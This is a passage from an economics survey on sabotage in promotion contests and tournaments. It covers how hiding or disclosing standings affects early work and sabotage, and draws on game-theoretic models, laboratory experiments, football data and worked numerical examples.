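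Contestants may still be able to guess who is ahead in other ways. Suppose that, in the numerical example with hidden standings, everyone knows that a given amount of work is a fifth less burdensome for Ann than for Ben or Cara. She will work 0.625 in each round while they work 0.5, so they can predict that she would be 0.25 ahead after two rounds without sabotage. Ben and Cara each aim two-thirds of their sabotage at her. Over the two rounds, she loses about 0.67 to sabotage and they lose about 0.42 each, which leaves all three with a one-third chance of winning.

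Ann still has a reason to work when the standings are hidden, because her rivals can respond only to the lead they expect her to have. If she did a little more than they expected, they wouldn't notice and wouldn't redirect any sabotage towards her, whereas they would respond to her actual lead if they could see it. Hiding the standings can therefore restore the incentive to work early, even if it doesn't protect contestants who have a reputation for being strong.

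Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest occasionally bringing in new contestants of unknown ability when past winners compete again. In the example, this would help Ann only if it gave Ben and Cara less reason to expect her to be ahead.

A known difference in starting positions causes a similar difficulty. If Cara starts the three-player game one step behind Ann and Ben, hiding the results of the first round doesn't hide her handicap. The hidden game then has no equilibrium in which all three follow fixed plans, because one of them can always gain by changing whom they attack or how often. The equal attacks in the earlier calculation therefore depend on all three players starting level.

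### What the organiser wants

Whether hiding the standings is worthwhile also depends on whether the organiser values the work done or what remains of it after sabotage. When sabotage is possible in both rounds of the three-player game, hiding the standings raises the work done from three steps to six, but nothing remains after sabotage whether they are hidden or shown.

Which count matters depends on what sabotage destroys. If Ben ruins Ann's sales, the firm loses them. If he persuades the director that Ann sold less than she did, he hurts her chance of promotion but the firm keeps the revenue. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues with this second kind of sabotage, where subjects could under-report their rivals' performance. In such cases, the firm can benefit from all six steps of work, although it may promote the wrong person.

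In some contests, the organiser would rather contestants put in less effort. Employees seeking promotion, for example, may spend their time flattering or even bribing the boss. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that sabotage can then be useful because it discourages such efforts. Showing everyone who is ahead in winning the boss's favour could reduce these efforts, which could return if the standings were hidden.

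The effect on early work can also reverse in a contest where only the worst performer loses out. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that contestants then have a reason to work hard early on, to avoid falling behind and being attacked. Hiding the standings would weaken that reason, because rivals could no longer target whoever had fallen behind.

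## Experiments that vary what contestants are told

In theory, hiding the standings encourages early work, but total sabotage may rise or stay the same, depending mainly on when contestants can attack. Researchers can test this in the laboratory by showing the standings to some groups, hiding them from others and recording every act of sabotage, which an employer can seldom do.

### Hiding who leads

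Gürtler and colleagues ran an experiment with three-person contests that lasted more than one round. Leaders attracted more sabotage when subjects could see the standings, and this discouraged early work. When the experimenters hid the standings, subjects put more productive effort into the early rounds.

This is good evidence that a visible lead attracts attacks and that hiding it encourages early work. The evidence on total sabotage is much weaker. In their summary of the experiment, Gürtler and colleagues claim that concealment increased productive effort, but not that it reduced sabotage. The increase in effort doesn't settle the question, because in theory concealment can restore early work with or without increasing sabotage.

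Hiding the standings should still spread the attacks more evenly across the group, even if there are just as many of them.

*Gender Differences in Sabotage* (Dato and Nieken, 2018) gives more detail on this experiment, which Nieken also worked on. Sabotage was a yes-or-no choice, so subjects couldn't respond to a bigger lead with a heavier attack. Men sabotaged significantly more than women. The amount of sabotage in a laboratory therefore depends partly on who takes part, which is a reason to rely more on comparisons between treatments than on the level in any one treatment.

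### Publishing ranks when there is no prize

In the promotion example, Ben wants to overtake Ann because the winner gets a better job. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, removed that motive by paying every subject one euro per period, whether or not they worked. Subjects decoded numbers into letters for up to two minutes in each of ten periods. The experimenters deliberately chose a boring task and left two magazines in each cubicle for anyone who preferred to read. Subjects worked in groups of three that changed every period, so nobody could carry a lead over or take revenge later.

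Each subject took part in one of four treatments. In the baseline, subjects saw only their own scores. In the ranking treatment, they also saw the scores of the other two at the end of each period. Some groups also saw symbols: a gold medal for the best performer and a donkey hat for the worst. The sabotage treatment kept the ranking and added a stage in which subjects could pay to lower their co-workers' scores. In the fourth treatment, they could instead pay to inflate their own. They could buy up to 20 extra points, each costing a twentieth of the period's wage.

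Subjects worked significantly harder when they knew they would see the ranking. Some also paid to sabotage their co-workers, although a higher rank earned them nothing. Contestants who cared only about money would not sabotage anyone if every rank paid the same. Lazear's remedy of narrowing the pay gap may therefore fail where the organiser publishes the ranking and people care about rank for its own sake.

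The opportunity to sabotage greatly reduced performance, both because saboteurs destroyed output and because some subjects worked less when they expected sabotage. Buying points for oneself also reduced performance, but by less. Subjects were less likely to sabotage schoolmates than people from other schools, so sabotage didn't depend only on the victim's rank. But they were more likely to inflate their own scores when competing with schoolmates.

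The experiment has no treatment in which subjects could sabotage without seeing the ranking, so it can't show how much sabotage hiding the ranking would have prevented. Hiding it might have prevented most of the sabotage, since subjects would have had little reason to pay for a rank that nobody could see. But a manager couldn't learn much from that result about a promotion contest, because Ben would still want the job if she hid the scores.

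Even without sabotage, publishing ranks doesn't motivate everyone. Charness and colleagues cite several studies in which feedback on relative performance increased effort under fixed pay, but they also cite work by Barankay suggesting that it can discourage the lowest performers.

### What contestants expect from their rivals

A contestant may sabotage a rival because she expects to be sabotaged, regardless of the standings. Dato and Nieken's experiment separates uncertainty about a rival's score from uncertainty about a rival's sabotage. They assigned 96 subjects to each of four treatments. Subjects competed in pairs for five periods, with a new opponent each period. In each period, they spent five minutes turning words into numbers, earning one point per letter. They then guessed how much their opponent would sabotage them, earning more for accurate guesses, and chose how much to sabotage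 their opponent.

A subject could take up to 70 points off the opponent, in steps of five. Taking *x* points cost 2*x*²/49 taler, the experiment's currency. The winner received 300 taler and the loser 120.

| Treatment | Opponent's score | Information about sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Hidden | None |
| Info | Shown | None |
| Learning | Shown | Earlier choices by subjects whose relative scores were similar to the opponent's |
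| Strategy | Shown | Subjects chose a response to each amount the opponent might inflict |

Under these rules, both kinds of information could matter. If Ben trails Ann by 10 points and she does not sabotage him, he can win by taking 15 points off her, which costs about 9 taler. If he trails by 65, he needs to take off the maximum of 70 points, which costs 200 taler, more than the 180 he would gain by winning. If he knows the score, he can judge whether overtaking her is worth the cost.

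Ann's best choice depends on what she expects Ben to do. If she leads by 10 points and expects no attack, she needn't spend anything. If she expects him to take 30 points off her, she will end up 20 behind unless she attacks too. Taking 25 points off him would put her 5 ahead and cost about 26 taler. So two people with the same lead and the same wish to win may choose different amounts of sabotage because one expects a heavier attack.

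Men sabotaged significantly more than women, and expected more sabotage from their opponents, in both the baseline treatment and the info treatment, which showed subjects the opponent's score. In the learning treatment, where subjects also saw what others had done in similar positions, men and women had similar expectations and chose similar amounts of sabotage. There was no significant difference in the strategy treatment either, including in how subjects responded to a known amount of sabotage. Dato and Nieken conclude that the difference comes from uncertainty about the opponent's sabotage. If men had cared more about winning, they should have sabotaged more even when they knew what the opponent would do.

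The gap between men and women could close because both groups sabotage a lot, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean less sabotage. But the experiment suggests that expectations are a separate cause of sabotage, and hiding the standings may not change them. If Ben thinks his colleagues are ruthless, he may sabotage one of them before he knows who is ahead.

### Hiding the number of rivals

In Stäbler's experiment on hiding the number of active contestants, subjects belonged to pools of three or five potential contestants, and each member of a pool had the same chance of taking part, either 25 or 75 per cent. In a pool of *n* members who each take part with probability *q*, a contestant has no rivals with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. The table compares hiding the number of contestants with announcing it.

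| Size of pool | Chance of taking part | Chance of having no rivals | Group performance when hidden | Average sabotage when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 0.4% | No difference | No difference |
| 3 | 75% | 6% | Higher | No difference |
| 5 | 25% | 32% | Higher | No difference |
| 3 | 25% | 56% | Higher | Slightly higher |

Every subject played under both rules. When Stäbler announced the number of contestants, subjects could choose a different amount of effort and sabotage for each possible number, but when he hid it, they had to make one choice that applied to all of them. He also donated money to charity according to the group's performance, so that sabotage did harm outside the contest.

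An invented example shows how performance can rise while average effort and sabotage stay the same. Ann has a rival half the time. If she knows when she has one, she does 10 units of work when she has a rival and none when she is alone. Her rival's sabotage destroys half her work, so her average output is 2.5 units. If she never knows, she does 5 units every time. Her rival, who is equally unsure, uses half as much sabotage, which destroys a quarter of her work. She then produces 3.75 units when she has a rival and 5 when she is alone, or about 4.4 on average. She also prepares sabotage when she is alone, but it harms nobody.

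Stäbler's theory predicts higher performance under concealment once the chance of being alone reaches about 1 per cent, and the results are consistent with that. A manager whose three candidates all know they have rivals can't expect the same benefit. The experiment also doesn't show whether concealment protects a leader, because subjects couldn't single anyone out for sabotage.

As Konrad predicted, subjects who knew the number of contestants chose less sabotage in larger groups. But in groups of three, four and five, they still chose more than the theory predicts. Stäbler suggests that people may enjoy winning more when they beat more rivals, or may harm others out of spite. He warns against relying on larger groups to prevent sabotage.

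### Visible scores in football

Evidence from professional sport involves larger rewards and real penalties. Deutscher and Schneemann (2017), in *The impact of intermediate information on sabotage in tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, studied German professional football between 2010 and 2013. Both teams can always see the score, so researchers can compare how teams behave when they are ahead, level or behind, but not how they behave when the score is hidden. Each team also has only one opponent, so the score can't affect which rival it sabotages.

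*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* studies European football and measures sabotage by fouls and by yellow and red cards. It finds that favourites who are losing badly are more willing than losing underdogs to step up their unsporting behaviour. This may reflect frustration rather than calculated sabotage, since a team that is far behind has little chance of winning however often it fouls. Fouls and yellow cards also become more common as the match goes on, perhaps because the stakes are higher near the end or because tired players mistime their tackles.

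Data from Spanish football better fit the idea that sabotage is more likely when the lead is within reach. In a 2010 study, Julio del Corral and colleagues found that referees were generally less likely to send a player off when the goal difference was larger. They also found that after the league increased the reward for a win, teams that were ahead became more likely to commit sabotage and have a player sent off. A leader may therefore sabotage rivals to protect its position, as well as being a target itself.

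Other evidence from professional teams doesn't support this. A study listed in *Articles in Refereed Journals*, a bibliography from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, examined a two-stage tournament in which teams knew the result of the first stage. Theory suggested that leading teams would sabotage their rivals to protect their lead and that trailing teams would take more risks, but the data supported neither prediction. This is evidence against sabotage by leaders, but it doesn't show whether rivals sabotage them.

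### Stakes, penalties and silence

The laboratory experiments use small sums. Subjects in the ranking experiment earned ten euros in wages over all ten periods, whereas a promotion can raise someone's income for years. Since a larger prize encourages both work and sabotage, an employer can't use these experiments to predict how many employees will sabotage a colleague. They are better evidence of whether hiding the standings increases or reduces early work.

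Subjects also know that the rules allow sabotage, can see its price before they choose it, and don't risk dismissal or prosecution. Harbring and Irlenbusch found in *Sabotage in Tournaments* that subjects did less damage when the instructions called it sabotage. Neutral wording, such as Stäbler's "Option A" for effort and "Option B" for sabotage, may therefore exaggerate the amount of sabotage, though it needn't distort a comparison between two treatments that use the same wording.

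Dato and Nieken changed opponents every period, which prevents revenge from influencing the results, but colleagues usually have to keep working together. Amegashie describes an experiment by Harbring and colleagues in which able contestants sabotaged one another more than they sabotaged less able ones, and contestants sabotaged less when their victims could identify them. Publishing the scores may therefore be less dangerous where employees can identify a saboteur than in an anonymous experiment.

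Standings are also easy to keep secret in the laboratory. The computer doesn't display them, and subjects have no reason to think the experimenter is hiding a close race or a wide gap. Gürtler and Harbring tested the harder case of a manager who can't commit to silence. In an office, Ben might also hear about Ann's sales from a customer, or notice that the director has started inviting her to meetings.

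## Partial, delayed and conditional disclosure

A manager who could keep the standings secret might still want to share them, because news of a close race can make people work harder. Models of contests without sabotage show when secrecy would leave her worse off.

### What silence costs the organiser

Aoyagi's *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (2010) analysed a two-stage contest between two equally able people. Luck affects their scores, and the higher total wins. Only the organiser sees the gap in scores after the first stage. She wants as much effort as possible and commits in advance to a feedback rule.

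In the second stage, each contestant works harder until a little more effort is no longer worth the added chance of winning. Under most common assumptions about luck, extra effort is most likely to change the result when the race is close, so news of a wide gap discourages both contestants.

Feedback doesn't change the average benefit of extra effort; it only makes contestants respond to the benefit in their own race. Suppose a little more effort is worth 4 in a close race and nothing in a race that is already decided, and the two are equally likely. Contestants who don't know which race they are in act as if it were worth 2. The table uses invented numbers to show how much contestants work under three assumptions about how the burden of a little more effort might rise with effort *e*.

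| Cost of a little more effort | Effort in a close race | Effort in a decided race | Average with feedback | Effort without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *e*² | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| √*e* | 16 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Aoyagi proved this pattern in general for equilibria where both contestants behave alike. If marginal cost (the cost of additional effort) rises faster and faster, as in the second row, disclosing nothing produces the most effort. If it rises more and more slowly, full disclosure produces the most. If it rises at a constant rate, the disclosure rule makes no difference. First-stage effort is the same in all three cases. If marginal cost rises faster at first and then more slowly, revealing only the gaps below some threshold is better than revealing them all. Nobody knows which of these shapes generally applies to real work, so a manager cannot rely on the theory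 as a general reason to publish.

The model also separates two facts that a ranking combines, the size of the gap and who leads. Both contestants work equally hard in the second stage, whoever is ahead, so only the size of the gap affects their effort. The organiser would therefore lose nothing by announcing the gap without naming the leader. Naming the leader without the gap would leave effort the same as under silence, because the contestants still wouldn't know how close the race is, and it would tell a saboteur whom to target.

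Disclosing interim progress can raise total output when contestants are unsure of their own ability and effort is more productive for able people. Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, modelled this by multiplying effort by ability. A contestant who learns that she is ahead concludes that she is probably able and works harder, while the one behind slackens, so more of the effort comes from the abler person. Contestants also work harder before the feedback, since a lead may convince a rival that he is outclassed. Ederer derived these gains in a version of the model in which a wide gap does not itself discourage anyone. In general, the organiser has to weigh them against that discouragement.

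Here contestants need to know their own position, and the extra early effort depends on the rival seeing that position too. If there were a third contestant and sabotage were possible, a lead meant to discourage Ben would also show him whom to attack.

Feedback can also teach contestants about the task. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, studies a research race in which nobody knows at first whether the project is feasible. News of a rival's progress makes success look more likely, but it can discourage those who are behind. According to *Chasing Contests*, they found that the organiser can benefit from staying silent at first and disclosing progress later. *Performance feedback in competitive product development* (Gross, 2017) found a similar tension in 4,294 commercial logo-design tournaments. Feedback reduced participation, but designers who get none have less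 information to help them improve their designs.

### Disclosing only some results

An organiser can also make disclosure depend on the standings. Goltsman and Mukherjee (2011), in *Interim Performance Feedback in Multistage Tournaments*, found that the best rule in their model is to disclose only if all workers have performed poorly. They warn that a rule that raises effort in the final stage may reduce it earlier. Their rule has an advantage if sabotage is possible, because there is no leader to attack when the organiser makes the announcement. Silence reveals more, because a worker who knows he did badly and hears nothing can infer that somebody else did well, and if he has only one rival, he knows who.

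In *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues (2023) let the organiser choose the prizes, the stopping rule and the feedback. Contestants work towards successes that arrive at random. In every contest design that maximises effort, each contestant always knows about her own successes. An earlier version of the paper describes a design that runs in cycles of fixed length. If anyone has succeeded by the end of a cycle, the contest ends and the successful contestants share the prize equally. Otherwise, the organiser tells everyone that nobody has succeeded and starts another cycle.

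These models leave out sabotage, but the cyclical design would give saboteurs little information to act on, because contestants learn of a rival's success only when the contest is over. The later paper also describes the design that produces the same effort in the shortest time, in which a set number of successes starts a countdown that gives contestants one last chance. Anyone who sees the countdown start learns that somebody has succeeded while there is still time for sabotage. A similar problem could arise with the design in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026), where the organiser withholds feedback in an early phase and then reveals each success immediately.

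Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, studied disclosure of ability rather than interim standings. Each of two contestants is either strong or weak, and knows only her own ability. The organiser wants to maximise total effort and can commit to a disclosure rule. The best rule is to reveal the contestants' abilities only when both are strong. A strong contestant who hears nothing knows that her rival is weak. A weak contestant never learns her rival's ability, so she keeps trying in case her rival is weak too. The result holds however common strong contestants are, provided that a contestant's chance of winning depends on her share of total effort, or on a similar formula in which effort counts for less.

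The gain from the best disclosure rule can be small. Suppose the prize is worth 100, strong contestants pay half as much for each unit of effort as weak ones, both types are equally common, and a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total effort. A new calculation from Serena's model gives an average total effort of about 70.8 under either full disclosure or silence, and 71.4 under the best rule. Compared with full disclosure, the rule raises effort from 66.7 to 69.0 when the contestants are unequal, but lowers it from 50 to 47.6 when both are weak.

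All these rules require the organiser to stick to them. In Serena's model, once the organiser knows the contestants' abilities, she wants to reveal more than the rule allows. If she can't commit to the rule, effort is the same as under full disclosure. Ederer reaches the same conclusion for an organiser who can withhold the gap between contestants but can't misreport it. If she can misreport it without penalty, contestants ignore her reports, and effort is the same as when she discloses nothing.

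### Testing whether silence gives the gap away

Gürtler and Harbring tested their own account of unravelling with 180 students, a third of whom acted as organisers and earned more when contestants worked harder. Each organiser saw a randomly assigned gap between two contestants and decided whether to reveal it. A decision to reveal always took effect in one treatment but only a third of the time in the other, where contestants who heard nothing didn't know whether the organiser had chosen to withhold the gap or had been unable to reveal it.

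| Gap | Predicted effort if revealed | Organisers choosing to reveal, always able | Organisers choosing to reveal, often unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 75% | 71% |
| 20 | 48 | 63% | 79% |
| 40 | 36 | 39% | 62% |
| 60 | 24 | 32% | 43% |
| 80 | 12 | 40% | 43% |

As predicted, organisers were more likely to reveal narrow gaps than wide ones. But most organisers who could always reveal the gap hid gaps of 40 and 60, although they should have announced every gap except perhaps the widest. They didn't learn to reveal more over the nine rounds.

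One reason may be that contestants didn't treat silence as very bad news. If they had reasoned as the theory assumes, they would have taken it to mean a gap of 80 and chosen an effort of 12. They chose about 46, compared with about 30 when the organiser announced a gap of 80, so hiding the widest gap increased effort. In the other treatment, the theory predicted an effort of 30 after silence, but contestants chose about 52. The difference between the treatments was in the predicted direction but only weakly significant.

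The students did not draw the full conclusion from silence, which is mildly encouraging for a manager who wants to protect a leader by saying nothing. But colleagues who know their manager well may infer more than the students did, and sabotage was not possible in the students' contest.

According to the theory, an organiser who wants competitors to try harder reveals narrow gaps and hides wide ones. An organiser who wants to protect the leader from sabotage should do the opposite, because rivals can cancel a narrow lead but not a wide one.

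### Five rules when contestants can sabotage

Suppose Ann is one step ahead of Ben and Cara, who are tied, before the final round. The prize is worth 100 and an attack costs 5. The table shows what Ben can work out under five disclosure rules, assuming he knows he isn't in front and has no other clues.

| Rule | What Ben can infer | Can he aim at Ann? |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Ann leads by one step | Yes |
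| Gap without names | Ann or Cara leads by one step | Even chance |
| Milestone without a name | Ann or Cara has reached it | Even chance |
| Private feedback on his own position | He is joint second, behind Ann or Cara | Even chance, unless he and Cara compare notes |
| Publication once the lead is beyond reach | Nobody has a safe lead yet | Only by guessing, until it is too late |

With a full ranking, Ben and Cara both attack Ann, and she gets nothing. If the manager announces only that somebody leads by one step, each of them has to guess who it is. The following results are new calculations from the rules of Gürtler and Münster's game.

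If Ben and Cara each choose a victim at random, there is a 25 per cent chance that both hit Ann and she loses, and a 25 per cent chance that neither does and she wins. In the remaining half of cases, exactly one of them hits her, and she is equally likely to win outright or tie for first place, depending on which of them she attacked. Her overall chance of winning is 62.5 per cent, so after paying for her attack she can expect 57.5 instead of 0.

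None of the three has a reason to change plans. Ann would get only 50 if she didn't attack. Ben and Cara each get 13.75, more than the 12.5 they would get by not attacking, and they can't target their attacks any better.

Leaving out the name helps Ann but increases sabotage. She suffers one attack on average instead of two, but the total number of attacks rises from two to three because she now has reason to attack too. Ben and Cara are much worse off than under a full ranking, which gave them 45 each.

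The rule also ends the standstill in the first round. If Ben and Cara do nothing, Ann can expect 57.5 by working, compared with 28.3 by also doing nothing. This assumes that when Ben and Cara hear that somebody has gone ahead, each thinks the other two players are equally likely to be the leader. Early attacks may also return, as they do under full concealment.

Announcing a milestone without naming who reached it works in much the same way if only Ann has reached it. It tells Ben less about the size of her lead, so he may waste an attack on someone he can't catch. But the number of contestants who have reached the milestone can reveal who they are. If the manager announces that two of the three have closed a major sale and Ben hasn't, he knows the other two did. In a race between two people, the first such announcement tells each of them who reached the milestone. The leader in *Chasing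 Contests* knows that any newly announced breakthrough must be the chaser's. Until he hears of one, he knows she hasn't made it and can safely put off work for longer.

With private feedback, the manager might tell Ann that she is first and tell Ben and Cara that they are joint second, one step behind. Each follower then has the same information as before, and Ann can again expect 57.5. This rule suits Ederer's setting, in which people work better when they know where they stand. Aoyagi points out that private feedback is harder to analyse, because contestants with different information may choose different amounts of effort.

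The weakness of private feedback is that Ben and Cara would gain by comparing what the manager told them. If they worked out that Ann was ahead, they would expect 45 each instead of 13.75. Talking may not reveal this, because Ann can also claim to be joint second. Written feedback is riskier because Ben and Cara could show each other their letters, and if Ann refused to show hers, they would know she was ahead. A manager should therefore give private feedback in a form that doesn't let recipients prove to anyone else what they were told.

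The last rule is to publish only when the leader is out of reach, so that disclosure doesn't put her in danger. Ann needs a lead of three steps against two rivals with one attack each, and would need ten against nine such rivals. Nobody can get three steps ahead in the first round of the three-player game, so there the rule amounts to full concealment.

In a longer contest, publication would come when the news is most discouraging, because it would tell the followers that they have lost. Until then, they can take silence to mean that the race is still open. Chen, Gao and colleagues make a similar point in *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (2026) about team contests that stop as soon as one side has won a majority of the battles. If the next battle goes ahead, everyone knows that neither side has won yet, so the organiser can't keep the earlier results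 completely secret.

A manager could instead announce in June that she will publish the scores on a fixed date in November, whatever they are. *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* concludes that the date changes the size of a report's effect on total effort but not its direction. Total effort is highest or lowest, depending on the contest, when the report comes at a particular date after the halfway point. In contests where feedback helps, waiting until after halfway may therefore raise effort, and it leaves rivals less time to act on the news. But rivals may still be able to catch the leader when the scores come out.

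### How a hidden name comes out

If contestants know their own positions, withholding the leader's name does not protect the leader in a contest of two. In a contest of three, each follower has a one-in-two chance of guessing who leads, and in a contest of ten, a one-in-nine chance. If every follower attacked one rival at random, the leader would face one attack on average, however many contestants there were. A named leader could face two attacks in a contest of three and nine in a contest of ten, so the benefit of anonymity grows with the number of contestants.

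Standings announced without names can still identify the leaders. If the manager announces that two of the three contestants share the lead and one is a step behind, the one behind knows who the leaders are.

Outside clues can undo the rest of the protection. Suppose that Ben and Cara each get an independent hint about who leads, that each hint is right with probability *q*, and that both act on their hints. If Ann attacks one of them, as before, her expected payoff is

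100(1 − q)(1 + q/2) − 5

Without useful hints, *q* is one-half and she gets 57.5. If the hints are right 80 per cent of the time, she gets 23, which is less than the 28.3 she would get by doing nothing in the first round. She stops working in the first round once *q* is above about 76 per cent. The manager may therefore lose the early work without ever naming Ann, because the office has a fairly good idea of who is ahead. An announcement that somebody has closed a major sale could be enough if it came the day after Ann's biggest client visited.

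Published numbers can also reveal information that an organiser has tried to remove. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, gives an example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. In tournaments between computer programs that can cooperate with or exploit one another, rewarding the top ranks encourages entrants to harm their opponents, even when doing so slightly hurts their own results. Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against programs in the other group and is ranked only within its own, so harming an opponent no longer improves its rank.

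The motive returns if outsiders combine the two rankings and give prestige to the overall winner. To prevent this, the organisers could publish only how far each program finished behind the best in its group. But both groups might contain the same simple program, such as one that never cooperates. If it finished 10 points behind the best program in the first group and 25 behind the best in the second, an observer could infer that the second group's winner scored about 15 points more, assuming the simple program did equally well in both. Publishing only the order within each group would prevent this comparison, but it would also hide how close the runner-up came to the winner.

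## When a leader hides its lead and when it announces it

A manager chose the disclosure rule in the contests above, but often nobody can set such a rule and Ann decides what her rivals learn. She can keep quiet about a lead if they can't see her results. Otherwise, she can hide her strength only by producing less.

### Working below one's ability

Ishida (2006), in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, studied two employees who compete for a bonus in each of two periods. Each is either able or less able and knows only their own ability. In each period, an employee can work, sabotage the other or do nothing, but doesn't have time to both work and sabotage. Each sees exactly what the other produced but not how hard they tried. Their employer has only a rough measure of who did better, so she can't protect anyone from sabotage by withholding the scores.

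The table uses invented numbers that fit Ishida's assumptions.

| Output | Works | Does nothing | Works but is a victim of sabotage | Does nothing and is a victim of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able employee | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Less able employee | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose Ann is able and Ben is not. If Ann works and Ben does nothing, he trails by 8. If he works too, he trails by 5. If he sabotages her instead, her output falls to 5 and he trails by 3. Sabotage narrows the gap more than working does because Ann's work is worth more than his. Against a less able colleague who works, Ben could draw level by either working or sabotage, and he would work because sabotage costs more.

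Ben's choice therefore depends on what he believes about Ann. If she produces 10 in the first period, he knows she is able. If she produces 5, she could be an able employee who is coasting or a less able one who is working hard, and she may prefer that he not know which.

Ishida compares this with the ratchet effect, in which a worker learns to hold back because the manager raises the target after every good month. Ann holds back for a similar reason, but she fears her rival's response rather than an employer's. Gürtler and Münster note that their three-player game has no ratchet effect because everyone's ability is common knowledge. Rivals in that game respond to a contestant's position, whereas in Ishida's model they respond to what they infer about her ability from her results.

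### Why a bigger bonus doesn't help

The employer would like everyone to work in both periods. In a revised version of the paper, Ishida (2012) proved that no pair of bonuses achieves this when sabotage is neither too easy nor too hard. If everyone works in the first period, their output reveals their ability, and a less able employee who faces an able one then won't work in the second period.

Suppose, for example, that working costs 1 and sabotage costs 1.2. An employee who produces 3 more than a colleague has a 65 per cent chance of the bonus, which rises to 73 per cent with a lead of 5 and 83 per cent with a lead of 8. If Ann works hard, Ben has a 17 per cent chance if he does nothing, 27 per cent if he works and 35 per cent if he sabotages her. Working is worthwhile for him only if the bonus is about 10 or more, but sabotage is worthwhile from about 6.7. Any bonus large enough to make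 working worthwhile therefore makes sabotage the better choice, and raising the bonus further widens the difference.

One remedy, which Ishida calls fast track, offers a large bonus in the first period and a smaller one in the second. With a second-period bonus of 6, for example, Ann still works, because work raises her chance of winning against an idle Ben from 65 to 83 per cent. Ben does nothing, because the bonus is too small to justify either work or sabotage. Fast track narrows the pay gap, as Lazear proposed, but only in the period when Ben knows whom he is facing. Ann no longer needs to hide her ability, but the firm loses Ben's second-period work.

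The other remedy, late selection, puts more of the reward in the second period. Ann then has more to lose from later sabotage, so she coasts in the first period and produces 5, the same as a less able employee who works. Ben learns nothing about her ability and works in both periods, but the firm loses Ann's first-period work. This remedy fails if able employees are too common, because Ben would suspect Ann of being able from the start.

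In the example, the firm loses 3 units of output for each less able employee under fast track, and 5 units for each able one under late selection. Ignoring any difference in the bonuses, the firm loses less output under fast track if more than 37.5 per cent of employees are able. Ishida therefore expects fast track in fields such as software and fashion, where a few talented people make most of the difference, and late selection in car manufacturing and consumer electronics, where every step has to go well. More accurate measurement of performance favours late selection. When able employees coast, the first-period contest is even, so accurate measurement makes work more likely to win the bonus. Under fast track, an able employee is already ahead of an idle rival in the second period, so accurate measurement gives her less reason to add to that lead.

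The 2006 version links the two remedies to promotion practices in the United States and Japan. It describes American firms as identifying stars early, while many Japanese firms don't distinguish between employees for roughly 10 to 15 years. This contrast fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because Ishida also cites explanations that don't involve sabotage, such as the difficulty of changing employers in Japan.

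Late selection also depends on Ann being unable to move to another employer. If other employers can see her results, she might work hard in the first period and then leave. Late selection is useful only if colleagues learn about one another quickly, since otherwise Ann could work hard without her colleagues noticing.

### What a hidden lead is worth

Hiding a lead is less wasteful when Ann can do the work and conceal the result. Suppose one round remains in the three-player game with a prize of 100 and attacks that cost 5. Ann is ahead, but Ben and Cara believe all three are level, and each picks a victim at random. The values for a hidden lead are new calculations from the rules of Gürtler and Münster's game.

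| Ann's lead over both rivals | Her payoff if she hides it | Her payoff if rivals know | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 57.5 | 0 | 57.5 |
| Two steps | 83.3 | 45 | 38.3 |
| Three steps | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If Ann hides a one-step lead, her prospects are the same as when her rivals knew that somebody led but not who. With a two-step lead, she wins outright unless Ben and Cara both happen to attack her. That happens a quarter of the time and leaves all three tied, so her chance of winning is 83.3 per cent. Attacking one of them would raise it to 87.5 per cent, but that gain is worth less than the 5 an attack costs.

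Secrecy therefore helps a leader most when she is only just ahead. The figures depend on how Ben and Cara choose their victims. If they attacked different players, as in the equilibrium where Ben attacks Cara and Cara attacks Ann, a hidden one-step lead would be worth 95 and a hidden two-step lead 100. Hiding would still gain Ann more with a one-step lead than with a two-step lead, and nothing with a three-step lead.

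If Ben alone discovers Ann's hidden one-step lead and attacks her, his expected payoff rises from 13.75 to 20. It would rise to 45 if he convinced Cara to attack Ann too, so a rival who discovers a hidden lead may soon tell the others.

If Ann's lead is already beyond reach, announcing it would keep Ben and Cara from wasting resources on two attacks. In this game Ann doesn't care about those attacks, because she wins anyway. If the attacks also destroyed sales on which she earned commission, she would have a reason to announce her lead.

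### Discouraging rivals

A leader might announce its lead to persuade rivals to give up, but announcing can be a mistake even when sabotage is impossible. *Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2010) models two firms that each spend money to win a prize. The firm that spends more wins, and neither gets its money back. Before each firm privately learns how much winning is worth to it, it can commit to sharing that information with its rival.

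Suppose each firm's value is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100. A new calculation from the paper's formulas gives these average profits.

| | Rival shares | Rival keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 16.7 | 11.0 |
| Firm keeps quiet | 22.7 | 16.7 |

Each firm does better by keeping quiet whatever its rival does, so sharing is strictly dominated. This holds even for the firm with the most to gain from frightening its rival. A firm that values the prize at 100 and keeps quiet spends 50, wins and makes a profit of 50. If it reveals its value, a rival with a value below about 37 gives up. But any other rival can use that information to judge how much to spend, and the firm's expected profit falls to about 37.

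The result also holds if the prize is worth the same to both firms and each privately knows its own cost of effort. This case is closer to a contest between people of different abilities.

The firms might still sign an agreement to share, since each expects 16.7 in this example whether both share or neither does. The agreement would reduce each firm's average spending from 16.7 to 13.9, because firms that know they are unequal compete less hard. Kovenock and colleagues argue that banning it could be worthwhile if the spending pays for research that benefits other people.

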